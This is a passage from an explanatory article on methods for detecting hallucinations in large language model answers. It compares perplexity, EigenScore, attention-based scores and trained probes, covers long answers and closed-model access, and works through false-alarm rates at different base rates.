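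Perplexity also outperformed EigenScore when models answered questions by following links in a database of facts. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.76, 0.63 and 0.74 for perplexity on three datasets, compared with 0.62, 0.60 and 0.64 for EigenScore.

The Attention Score has one encouraging set of results, in mathematics. Across four models, Binkowski and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.75 on school problems and 0.70 to 0.77 on a second set of word problems. It is unclear whether they treated a higher or a lower score as a sign of hallucination.

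### Long answers

If one of thirty claims in a biography is false, a single score for the whole passage can at most suggest that something is wrong, and the reader still has to check all thirty. Perplexity can be broken down by token, but a low-probability token does not always mark a doubtful fact.

EigenScore is harder to break down into scores for parts of an answer. It represents each sampled answer by the hidden state of its last token. After a short answer such as "electors", that state can mostly represent the answer itself. After several paragraphs, the model uses the state to predict what comes next, which may be the end of the text, and this prediction doesn't require the state to preserve a birth date from the first paragraph.

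Long answers to the same prompt can also differ without any of them being false. For example, some biographies of a physicist might describe her research and others her teaching. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests, EigenScore did no better than guessing on long factual answers.

Labels for long answers can be just as unreliable. When Cheng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarize news articles without reasoning, word matching gave a correctness score of 22% and sentence similarity gave 92%. Neither method checks the claims in a summary one by one.

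Splitting an answer into sentences only partly helps. For example, a detector cannot judge "She won it again two years later" without knowing what "it" refers to and when she first won. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore extracts individual facts and checks them against other sampled responses. It performs about as well as leading sampling methods at the sentence level and also identifies which fact is doubtful.

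Trained probes can locate errors without extra samples. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* uses them to score names and other entities while the model writes. The paper also tests whether Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B can judge their own claims. The models showed some ability to do this on trivia answers, but their AUROC on long answers was only 0.58 to 0.68, and the paper recommends reading the internal states instead.

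Other language models also struggle to locate errors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models as detectors in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, using more than 42,000 examples that included records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The models had a basic ability to recognize that an example contained a hallucination, but they had difficulty finding and correcting the error and detecting hallucinations by agents. Web search and extra reasoning helped only partly.

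### What a closed model lets a user calculate

The available scores depend on what the provider returns:

| Access | Scores a user can calculate |
|---|---|
| Text only | Word overlap between samples, or the counting version of semantic entropy |
| Text and token probabilities | Also perplexity, and logit entropy if the interface lists the most likely alternatives |
| Model weights | Also EigenScore, the Hidden Score and the Attention Score |

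Providers decide which of their models return token probabilities, so a perplexity detector built for one model may not work with its successor. If an interface returns probabilities for the final answer but hides the reasoning, perplexity will not measure uncertainty in the hidden part. Outsiders need the weights to compute scores from hidden states and attention maps, although the provider could compute those scores itself. Even when the weights are available, efficient software often doesn't store full attention maps, and Binkowski and colleagues note that their attention-based detector would need specialized code to run efficiently.

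Losing access to hidden states may not make detection much worse. In *OpenHalDet*, word overlap between samples had an average AUROC of 69.2% for Llama-3.2-3B and 60.9% for Qwen3-8B. EigenScore, which needs the hidden states of those samples, had averages of 65.1% and 60.9%.

A user can also run a closed model's answer through an open substitute, as LLM-Check does, but perplexity then measures how likely the substitute finds the text. Suppose the original model gives the possible answers to a question probabilities $p_i$ and the substitute gives them $q_i$. Over many sampled answers, the substitute's average negative log-probability is

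$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term on the right is the original model's entropy, which reflects its uncertainty. The second measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and the user sees only the sum of the two terms.

For example, the original model might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible years on one question, and 0.5 each on another. Its entropy is then 0.33 on the first question and 0.69 on the second. If the substitute knows nothing about either subject and always gives each year 0.5, every answer to both questions scores 0.69.

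EigenScore keeps more information about the closed model. If the user samples several answers from the closed model and runs them through the substitute, their spread still reflects how much the closed model's answers vary, although the measured distance between two wordings depends on the substitute.

### False alarms per thousand answers

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, one in ten was wrong and three out of four warnings were false. The table covers other error rates. It uses the higher detection rate that Sriramanan and colleagues measured with Vicuna-7B, 24.6% at a 5% false positive rate, and assumes that these rates hold for other texts:

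| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 123 | 25 | 17% |
| 100 | 25 | 45 | 65% |
| 20 | 5 | 49 | 91% |
| 5 | 1 | 50 | 98% |

The first row matches the balanced set in the original test. With 20 errors per 1,000 answers, a reviewer would have to check 54 flagged answers to find five errors, and the other 15 would go unflagged. At these detection rates, most flagged answers would be wrong only if more than about 17% of all answers were wrong.

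Even a detector that caught all 20 errors would raise 49 false alarms, so 71% of its warnings would be false. For half the warnings to be correct at the original detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%. Domain shift could push the false positive rate above 5% if users apply a threshold chosen for one kind of text to another kind.

Scoring each claim separately can add to the false alarms. If a detector flags 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an entirely correct answer with thirty claims has a 79% chance of getting at least one warning.
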